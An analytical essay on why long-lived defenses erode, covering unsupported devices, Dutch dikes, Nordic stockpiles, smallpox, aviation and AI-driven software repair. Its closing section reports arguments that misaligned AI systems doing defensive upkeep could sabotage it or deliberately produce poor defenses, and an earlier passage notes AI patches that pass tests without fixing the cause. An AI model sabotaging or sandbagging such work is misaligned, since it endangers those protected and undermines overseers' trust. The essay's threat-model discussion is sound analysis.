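Governments have started to treat unsupported edge devices as a hazard. In February 2026, a fact sheet from the FBI and other American and British agencies warned that state-backed attackers were using unsupported firewalls and routers to get into networks and stay there. The same month, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to list all their edge devices and replace the unsupported ones within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The order also covers equipment that contractors run for the agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. In October, federal security chiefs were still testing how quickly agencies could deal with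 the devices on their existing budgets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026).

Speed has become a problem for supported systems too. In June, CISA issued a second directive, telling agencies to decide what to patch first by real-world risk instead of a severity score, according to Mascellino's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026). Agencies wouldn't need such an order if they could patch everything promptly. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies three days to fix internet-exposed systems after attackers began using a flaw in a Cisco product that controls who can log in to a network.

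In October 2026 researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind as many as 70 percent of websites. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many of these sites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. Owners with a supported version of PHP could install the patch. CISA told everyone still using older versions to take their systems offline until they could upgrade, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). A small business whose website was built years ago by someone who has since moved on might have to close the site.

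The evidence suggests that new flaws outpace repair in some systems but not in others. Repair is ahead where one organization controls the code, pays people to fix it and can send fixes straight to users, as with Firefox. It has clearly fallen behind on unsupported devices. Open-source projects with few paid staff are in between. Before 2026 they were probably keeping pace at best, and AI-generated reports have since arrived faster than their maintainers can handle, though each flaw they fix leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. Nobody has the data to tell whether repair is keeping up in applications written by AI.

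Android's new code is far safer than its old code, but in November 2026 Google fixed a critical memory flaw in a media code file that dates from 2017. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a phone without the owner doing anything. Android 13 and older versions no longer get fixes, and 43.6 percent of active devices run them, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). That is about 1.7 billion devices if nearly 4 billion are in use. Google hasn't said whether the flaw affects those versions, but if it does, most of their owners would have to buy a new phone to be rid of it.

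## Which defenses have lasted for decades, and what kept them up?

Some defenses have lasted for half a century or more. Well-known examples include Dutch dikes, Finnish emergency stockpiles, the eradication of smallpox and airline safety. All four lasted through long periods when the public had little reason to think about the danger.

### Dutch dikes

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm broke through the sea dikes of the southwestern Netherlands. The flood killed 1,836 people and cost the country about a tenth of a year's output. The government set up a committee to decide how strong the dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as a question of cost and benefit.

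Suppose a flood would destroy property worth V and has a chance p of happening in any year. The expected loss is p × V a year, which is worth p × V/δ today if the government discounts the future at a yearly rate δ. Each extra meter of dike costs k, and p shrinks exponentially with height at a rate of α per meter, so building a little higher saves α × p × V/δ per meter. Building higher pays until that saving equals k, which makes the best yearly chance of flooding

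p* = k × δ/(α × V)

As an invented example, suppose a meter costs €100 million and cuts the chance of flooding by a factor of ten (so α is 2.3), the discount rate is 2 percent, and a flood would do €10 billion of damage. Then p* is about 1 in 11,500. The committee chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 for the most crowded part of Holland.

If new houses behind the dike double the value of the property there, the optimal flood probability p* halves. A standard fixed in 1960 would therefore become too lax as the country grew richer, which is the levee effect. The Dutch have since tightened the standard so that by 2050 nobody behind the main dikes should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000.

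Dutch water managers must reassess the main flood defenses every 12 years against the latest knowledge and standards (Noorderzijlvest Water Authority, *Sea dyke requires attention in certain areas; no immediate danger*) and strengthen any that fall short. The round completed in 2022 showed that dikes needed upgrading in more places, according to the Delta Programme (2024), the national plan for flood protection and fresh water.

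The Dutch flood protection act came after work on the river dikes had stalled for years. The government had put most of its effort into the coast after the 1953 flood, and the river work stalled partly because residents didn't want to lose old houses and trees to wider dikes. In early 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose so high that about 250,000 people had to leave their homes. The dikes held, and the act, which set standards for them, took effect in 1996.

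Elected water boards, some dating from the Middle Ages, run most of the dikes and levy their own tax. Voters choose them separately from town councils, so a board can't cut dike work to pay for schools. In November 2026 one of them, Hollandse Delta, raised its tax for 2027 by an average of 10 percent, prioritized safety and maintenance, and postponed other work, according to Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026). A tenant living alone will pay €272, €24 more than in 2026. The national government adds money from the Delta Fund, which it reserves for large water projects.

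The Netherlands hasn't had a deadly sea flood since 1953, but this is weaker evidence of sound defenses than it seems. An area with a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year, ten times the chance set by the standard for Holland, would still have a 93 percent chance of going 73 years without a flood. Only inspection can show whether an area meets the standard, and the results are not very reassuring. The water agency Rijkswaterstaat runs 530 kilometers of national defenses, and about 67 percent of their dike sections and 63 percent of their structures met the standard in the first report, from 2021 (Delta Programme figures).

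The Dutch storm surge barriers, huge gates that close against high seas, are a clearer case of decay than the dikes, which can fail a new, stricter standard without having got any worse. Two of the six barriers did not meet the legal requirements in 2025, and Rijkswaterstaat rated their condition "moderate" for the first time, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. Harold van Waveren, a senior flood adviser, blames a maintenance backlog. The barrier near Rotterdam is allowed to fail at most once in a hundred closures, and its control software needs replacing. He says staff could disconnect the software and close the gates by hand, and that the Netherlands is still the best-protected delta in the world.

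Rising seas will make the barrier close more often. If 1 in 100 closures fails, closing once every ten years means one failure every thousand years on average, while closing three times a year means one every 33 years. So the barrier would have to become more reliable just to keep the country as safe as it is now.

The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the programme's measures will cost €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, give or take €4 billion, against a budget of €29 billion. The province of Zuid-Holland puts the gap at €12 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*. In roughly ten years, managers brought 230 of the 1,400 kilometers of weak dikes up to standard, and would have to work about twice as fast to finish by 2050.

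Co Verdaas, the delta commissioner, who oversees the program, says the Netherlands must at least double its water spending, now about 1 percent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year (Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026)). Asking for money is part of his job, but he was also presenting a review that the program must carry out every six years. He told CNN that the Dutch trusted their engineers so completely that "we forgot how vulnerable we are," according to Dutch Water Sector. Even the Dutch seem to have grown complacent. But because the law sets a standard, officials can measure the shortfall in kilometers and euros, and they published it before anyone drowned.

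### Finland's fund and Sweden's bonfire

Finland stores about nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products, along with medicines, fertilizer and animal feed, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. Many companies must also hold reserves. Parliament passed the law behind the present system in 1992, when it would have been easy to cut the spending because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Finland was in a severe depression.

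A fee on energy pays for Finland's stockpiles. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, as the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances* describes, so the stockpiles don't compete with hospitals and pensions for funding every year. The agency, which runs the stockpiles, had around 50 staff in 2020.

The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the fee's yearly revenue had almost halved since the early 2000s after inflation, and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling. At 2 percent inflation, a fee that stays the same in euros loses almost 40 percent of its value in 25 years. The fee also fell mostly on fossil fuels, which Finns have been using less. Meanwhile, some other agencies had put no money of their own into critical work, and the fund ended up paying the salaries of officials at the national cybersecurity center.

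In April 2026 a new law moved the National Emergency Supply Agency's running costs to the state budget, raised the fee and shifted most of it to electricity (National Emergency Supply Agency, *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply*, 2026). The fee should bring in about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million, or roughly €16 per Finn, in 2027 (National Emergency Supply Agency, *Funding*). The agency's funding had eroded for about two decades before Parliament fixed it, after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

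Sweden had a similar system, and for a while a larger one. *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* (Hägglund, 2020) describes its stores of food, oil and medicine and one of the world's biggest air forces in the 1950s. Sweden called this combination of military and civilian preparation "total defense". After the Cold War, the government judged an attack unlikely for the next ten years. Following defense bills passed between 1999 and 2004, it sold, gave away or destroyed its stocks. It burned 7.3 million protective masks and cut its field hospitals from about fifty to two.

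Sweden dismantled its defenses deliberately. Its governments reviewed the threat every few years and acted on their conclusions. They were right that nobody would invade in the following decade, but wrong about rebuilding. A country can safely scrap a defense only if it would have more warning of a threat than the time it needs to rebuild. Sweden dismantled its system in about five years and revived its total defense strategy in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea. Eleven years later it is still rebuilding. The 2026 budget proposal set aside 575 million kronor (about $60 million) for emergency grain stores in the north, according to Miller Magazine's *Sweden launches first grain stockpiles under total defense plan* (2025). In March the government gave municipalities 1.4 billion kronor for generators, supplies and secure meeting places (Novinite's *Sweden Prepares for Worst* (2026)).

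Sweden adopted its first national strategy for emergency supplies only in July 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Ny strategi ska stärka Sveriges försörjningsberedskap*, 2026). In September, the government was still preparing to bring back an organization to repair vital infrastructure after an attack (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen förbereder återupprättandet av Sveriges bygg- och reparationsberedskap*, 2026).

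Sweden made a separate mistake with its masks. It had stored them for war and gave them up when that risk fell, although the risk of an epidemic had not fallen. It also assumed that it could buy what it needed from other EU countries, but France and Germany stopped exporting some medical goods early in the Covid pandemic. Finland had masks to hand out in March 2020, but the chief executive of its emergency supply agency resigned after the agency spent millions of euros on Chinese masks that weren't fit for hospitals.

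Comparing Finland and Sweden can't isolate the effect of the fund. Both are rich, with small populations, but Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia and fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, while Sweden last fought a war in 1814. Given that border and history, Finns might have kept paying for grain stores out of an ordinary budget.

### What is left to do about smallpox

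The defense against smallpox needs the least upkeep of the four, because health workers eradicated the disease. The virus infected only people, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one vaccination protected for years, so teams could find each case and vaccinate everyone around it. The intensive campaign that began in 1967 cost about $300 million. Ending routine vaccination and treatment is usually estimated to save more than $1 billion a year.

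Two laboratories, the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR near Novosibirsk in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus with WHO's approval (WHO's report of a 2014 meeting). A committee set up in 1999 oversees all research on the live virus and the safety inspections of both sites (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*). The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying the stocks, to the frustration of the People's Health Movement, a campaign group. Between 2020 and 2023 the research included reading the genomes of old samples and improving tests, according to WHO slides.

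Gareth Williams, a doctor who has written about smallpox, argued for destroying the remaining stocks of the virus because scientists have already sequenced many strains and can make its key proteins without it, and because an escape could be catastrophic (The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*). Supporters of keeping the stocks want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. Destroying them would also achieve less than it once would have, because synthetic biology has made it possible to create the virus anew, according to WHO (2019). The official list of stocks may also be incomplete. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at a US government campus near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus.

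The remaining defense against smallpox is a reserve of vaccine, and governments have kept it up unevenly. The United States has enough of an older vaccine for its whole population, but it causes more side effects. The country had also bought more than 20 million doses of a newer, safer vaccine but let nearly all of them expire. When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, reached the country in May 2022, the national stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses of the newer vaccine. The manufacturer in Denmark held more, but clinics were short of vaccine for the first weeks of the outbreak.

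Eradicating smallpox probably helped mpox spread. Smallpox vaccine is thought to prevent about 85 percent of mpox infections, and hardly anyone born since 1980 has had it. Suppose mpox has an R0 of 1.5 in a population with no immunity. If 80 percent of people have had the vaccine, each patient infects 1.5 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.8), or about 0.5 others, and outbreaks die out. Once the vaccinated share falls to 25 percent, each patient infects about 1.2 others and outbreaks can grow, even if the virus hasn't changed.

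As a rough illustration, Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported in 2010 that mpox had become about twenty times as common in one part of Congo as it had been in the early 1980s. People vaccinated against smallpox had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the later outbreaks have other causes too, including new strains and spread through sexual contact. WHO still considered the African upsurge of mpox an international emergency in June 2025 (*Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025) and lifted it that September.

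Eradicating smallpox lowered the yearly cost of defending against it to almost nothing. It also raised the damage that somebody could do by bringing the virus back, because well over half of the people now alive have no protection against it. Even so, few people regret eradication, since smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century.

### Airlines

Flying has become safer decade after decade, even though crashes are now too rare to worry most passengers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra at MIT calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

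Aviation rules require people to study accidents and near accidents. Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes must open an investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent other crashes, not to assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this in the United States, and has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can't give orders, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. European law requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report dangerous events within 72 hours, and limits their employers' power to punish honest mistakes.

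Investigators therefore don't depend on crashes for their evidence, and they stay informed about the danger in years when nobody dies.

Taxes on tickets and fuel go into a federal trust fund that pays for most of the FAA's work, but Congress has to vote each year to release the money. During the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, air traffic controllers worked without pay, and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports because too few controllers were turning up.

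From early 2009, American passenger airlines went nearly sixteen years without a major fatal crash. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then went through the FAA's existing records and found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had these warnings but had not acted on them. Compulsory reporting helps only if someone has to read the reports and has the power to change something. In a different lapse, the FAA left much of the safety approval for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of these planes then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

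### What the long-lived defenses share

Five features recur in these cases, though no case has all of them in full.

| | Earmarked money | Legal standard | Forced rehearsal | Owner with one job | Built-in defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch dikes | Water board taxes, Delta Fund | Maximum flood risk | Yearly test closure of the Rotterdam barrier | Water boards, mostly | Dikes and dams, but not barriers |
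| Finnish stockpiles | Energy fee | Targets with no price attached | Exercises, mostly voluntary | Supply agency | No |
| Smallpox since 1980 | No | Limit on who may hold the virus | No | WHO committee, for oversight only | Not needed, threat removed |
| US airlines | Ticket and fuel taxes | Rules for each aircraft and crew | Regular simulator checks | NTSB, for investigation only | Partly, in aircraft design |

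Earmarked money protects a defense from yearly bargaining but not from slow erosion, as the Finnish fee and the American preparedness grants show. Who can raise the tax also matters. A Dutch water board can set a higher rate when its costs rise, while the Finns needed a new law to do so. The defense against smallpox has lasted without a dedicated tax, probably because two laboratories and a committee cost so little.

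A legal standard works best when breaking it has immediate consequences. An airliner that misses a required inspection can't fly, so its owner loses money that day, whereas Dutch dike managers have until 2050 to meet their standard. The Finnish government sets targets for supplies, but auditors found that it hadn't stated their cost or order of priority. The basis of the standard also matters. The Dutch formula uses storm statistics and the damage a flood would do, while Sweden based its defenses on how likely an attack looked and gave them up when that estimate fell. For threats from human enemies, whose plans are hard to see, a standard based on the damage they could do seems safer, although it will sometimes mean paying for defenses against attacks that nobody is planning.

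Rehearsals reveal faults that written standards miss. The Rotterdam barrier closes for a test every year before the storm season, and in December 2023 it closed automatically for a real storm. Airline captains practice engine fires and other emergencies in a simulator about every six months. Nobody is required to rehearse a smallpox outbreak, and the shortages in the American stockpile came to light only when mpox arrived.

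Of the features compared here, having an owner with only one job explains least about which defenses lasted. COPEG's only job was to run the screwworm barrier in Panama, and it still lost control of the fly. Sweden's government closed its dedicated civil preparedness agency in 2002. Airline safety and Dutch dikes each have an owner and a separate body that measures how well the defense is working and publishes the results. COPEG had no direct test of how its flies performed in the wild, so outsiders had little to measure. An independent check may matter most, although such a pattern is easy to find after seeing how the cases turned out.

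Built-in defenses reduce the upkeep that people have to sustain. After 1953 the Dutch closed several estuaries with dams, which shortened the coastline they had to defend by about 700 kilometers. Terrain warning systems in cockpits prevent crashes even when the crew has grown complacent, and memory-safe code prevents flaws that programmers have forgotten about. In some places the Dutch chose movable barriers to preserve shipping and tidal wildlife. Of all the sea walls, these are the most like a standing defense, and Deltaprogramma (2026), the latest edition of the Dutch plan, already calls for preparing for the end of their working lives in the second half of this century.

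### What four cases can't prove

These cases were chosen because the defenses lasted, so they have the opposite bias from a collection of resurgences. If 80 percent of all defenses had earmarked money, whether they lasted or not, the chance that four picked at random would all have it is 41 percent. A feature the survivors share is therefore weak evidence of what kept them up unless we also know how common it is among the defenses that failed.

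Neither wealth nor a small population is enough to keep a defense going. Few countries could spend €600 per person on water every year, but Sweden was as rich as Finland and about as easy to govern, and it did not keep up its defenses. Wealth may not be necessary either. After a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970 in what is now Bangladesh, the country built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed about 3,400.

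A visible threat is harder to rule out as the reason these defenses lasted. Much Dutch farmland lies below sea level, Finland borders Russia, plane crashes make headlines around the world, and cyclones hit Bangladesh every few years. Smallpox is the exception, because nobody under about fifty has seen a case, and a wealthy government let its newest smallpox vaccine expire. One example isn't proof, but it suggests that these institutions may have needed reminders of the danger, which a world that had beaten engineered pandemics would not have.

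The four defenses have also rarely faced enemies who study them. No one has blockaded Finland since it set up its fund, and storms are no more likely when maintenance budgets fall. In 2001 airlines were good at preventing accidents but badly prepared for hijackers who wanted to crash the plane. They then fitted reinforced cockpit doors, a built-in defense. In 2015 a suicidal Germanwings copilot used one of these doors to lock out his captain and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

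## Could AI systems do the upkeep?

Taxes, laws and drills kept people working on the defenses that lasted. AI systems might do much of this work without them. A program that searches code for flaws doesn't get bored or inattentive after a month of finding nothing, as a human guard does, and it can run every night on every new version of the software. If it can also write the repairs, the yearly burden that firms and legislatures grow tired of might shrink to a small expense.

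Lower costs would help, because a cheap defense is less tempting to cut. California let its mask stockpile lapse to save at most $5.8 million a year, and might have kept it if the saving had been only $58,000. But even cheap defenses can lose their funding. Yongcheng, the Chinese city where malaria returned, stopped spending on the disease when the cost was less than 10,000 yuan a year.

Software is the best place to test whether AI systems can do the upkeep, because they can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix without touching anything physical. People still have to hang bed nets and change air filters, unless robots take over that work too.

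### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated software repair in a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned points for proving a flaw was real with an input that made the program fail, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

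The AI systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The average patch in the final took 45 minutes. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed analysis of the contest, instead reports 25 such flaws found and 12 patched.

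DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. Repairs cost more. Based on the budget shares that Zhang and colleagues report, the winner, Team Atlanta, used about $103,000 of computing and AI credits and correctly matched 34 patches to their flaws. That is about $3,000 per matched patch, including the cost of finding the flaw, and is still cheap compared with a skilled engineer's time.

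Reliability decided the contest. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and nobody was allowed to restart them. Another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. AI systems that do the upkeep also need maintenance, and over decades they would run into many more unexpected problems than in a six-day contest.

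Zhang and colleagues also checked whether patches that pass the tests are correct. They gave two simple AI agents a proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. One agent produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of them. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected its work on 26. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover.

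Both agents used a model from early 2025, so current ones should make fewer mistakes. The costs may be more informative than the mistakes. The AI cost $341, while the human checking took two person-weeks, which at $3,000 a week is nearly 18 times as much. Machines can do some of the checking, and the contest teams with the most accurate patches tended to attack their own patches or have an AI criticize them. But accuracy among five of the finalists ranged from 23 to 100 percent, and the perfect score may partly reflect which flaws that team happened to patch.

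### Repairs that wait for people

The many flaws that AI found in 2026 show where repair stalls outside a contest. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws that all its models have found in open-source software.

| By 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The AI had flagged | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Those firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers (3,225 without that check) | 5,087 |
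| Maintainers had fixed | 629 |

Human checking limits the speed of the early stages, according to Anthropic, and volunteers' time limits the speed of the last one. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The gap between flagged flaws and fixes is widening. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 flagged flaws and 421 fixes about five months after the project began in April. By November, the AI had flagged another 11,813 and maintainers had fixed another 208, or one fix for every 57 new candidates.

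The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 percent. He also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes when its dashboard showed 421. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the data fishy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Still, sorting the serious flaws from the trivial ones is more work for the same few people.

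Repair is faster when a firm owns the code. Anthropic says business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Then users have to install the fix. An official from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA, said health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Suppose writing the patch accounts for 14 of those 491 days. If AI writes it in 45 minutes, the hospital is still exposed for 477 days, 3 percent less. Hospitals have reasons to be slow, since an update that crashes a ventilator can kill someone. AI could help by testing patches on copies of the equipment, but the hospital has to agree to use the AI.

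Many operators of critical infrastructure have not adopted AI systems that search for software flaws. After the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA paid teams to look for real flaws, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Yet Theori, which came third, had signed up fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. A manager at Trail of Bits, the runner-up, warned that a company scanning its code with Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 before noticing. His firm offers a free alternative, but someone still has to pay for the computers it runs on. These systems protect software only while they are funded, and a manager who has seen no attack for years may cancel the subscription.

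### Attackers with the same tools

Attackers have AI too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use it in real attacks. A defense that was good enough last year may therefore fail this year.

Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a rate of a per year and defenders remove it at a rate of d per year. If the two are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that attackers find the flaw before defenders remove it is a/(a + d). With a = 0.25 and d = 0.75, it is 25 percent. If AI makes both sides five times faster, it remains 25 percent. If only the attackers speed up, because the defenders' repairs still wait for people, it rises to 1.25/(1.25 + 0.75), or 62.5 percent. Defenders who kept up their old effort would then remove the flaw first only half as often as before, and would have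 to work five times faster to restore the original odds.

Defenders do have advantages that the formula ignores, such as being able to search their code before releasing it and watch their own networks. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines how AI would affect nine arguments that attackers have the edge and nine that defenders do. It concludes that AI would help attack in some ways and defense in others, with no single answer. The paper predates the models that found thousands of flaws in 2026, but those models haven't settled the question either, since they help whoever acts on their findings first.

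### Proof instead of patching

Formal verification offers a way out of the race to find bugs before attackers do. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was some 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. After that, they no longer had to fix coding errors in the verified part, as developers of ordinary software must keep doing. But each new feature required more proof. One change that affected less than 5 percent of the code took about 17 percent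 of the original proof effort. Verification therefore replaces bug fixing with proof maintenance, which only a few experts can do.

AI could make that second kind cheap. *A benchmark for vericoding*, a 2025 paper by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs from more than 12,000 specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Most of these programs were far smaller than an operating system. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

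A proof is also unusually easy to accept from an untrusted AI, because the checker rejects a bad proof whether the AI made a mistake or tried to cheat. Reviewers don't have to read 200,000 lines of proof, but they do have to read the specification. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, all in parts that the proofs didn't cover: the specifications, the verification tools and the surrounding unverified code. A hospital's records system has no agreed mathematical description of what it should do, and writing one may be harder than writing the program.

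### People who lean on the machine

If AI does most of the upkeep, people get less practice at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to step in when something goes wrong. Those people then have to handle the hardest cases with skills they seldom use.

In the model of forgetting in the aircraft factory, a team's experience settles at a level proportional to the amount of work it does. If AI takes over nine-tenths of repairs, the team's experience eventually falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and each remaining repair takes four to five and a half times as much labor. This is a rough estimate, since fixing code may not resemble building airliners.

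*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) drew the most attention. It covered four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. After the tool arrived, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

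Three months is a surprisingly short time for an expert to lose that much skill, and other explanations are possible. The doctors' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period, including 734 done with AI, so they may have been tired or rushed. Detection with the AI was 25.3 percent, which is lower than before the tool arrived, although randomized trials have usually found that such tools raise detection. Something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have grown less careful, with the AI making up only part of the difference. The study wasn't a randomized comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

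Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched the automation off. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the plane was and noticing that an instrument had failed. Maintainers who supervise AI might likewise keep the ability to write code but lose their sense of how the whole system fits together.

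Automation complacency is a separate problem, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The effect disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same weakness in experts and concluded that practice doesn't eliminate it.

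The psychologist Neville Moray objected that rarely checking a reliable machine can be sensible, since people have other things to do. He has a point, and a firm that reads every line of a very good AI's patches is probably wasting money. But the right amount of checking depends on the machine's failure rate and how much harm a failure does, and a firm that hardly ever checks won't know the failure rate.

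Organizations can keep skills alive by making people practice. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A software team could likewise have people make some of its repairs by hand, but it would be paying them for work a machine does faster, and that expense tends to look wasteful after ten years without a serious incident.

### Defenders that share a blind spot

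Adding AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 10 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, all five miss only 0.001 percent of flaws. But if 4 percent of flaws are of a kind none of them can detect, together they miss at least 4 percent, and adding reviewers with the same weakness doesn't lower that. An attacker who learns what kind of flaw they miss can exploit it wherever those reviewers are used.

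Human programmers have this problem too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, then ran every version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because people find the same things difficult. AI models also seem to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

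Shared defenses have already caused trouble without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Firms had good reason to buy the same well-regarded product, and they will have similar reason to buy the best AI.

### If the AI doesn't want the defenses to work

AI systems that do the upkeep could also sabotage it. This is Kokotajlo's main argument in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to Buterin's essay. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the most advanced AIs are all misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and the companies don't know it. Those AIs would have to supply Buterin's sensors, filters and immune boosters, and Kokotajlo expects them to sabotage whatever would get in the way of their plans. The AI researcher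 Abram Demski adds in the comments that they could fail to produce a crucial defense, or make a poor version of it.

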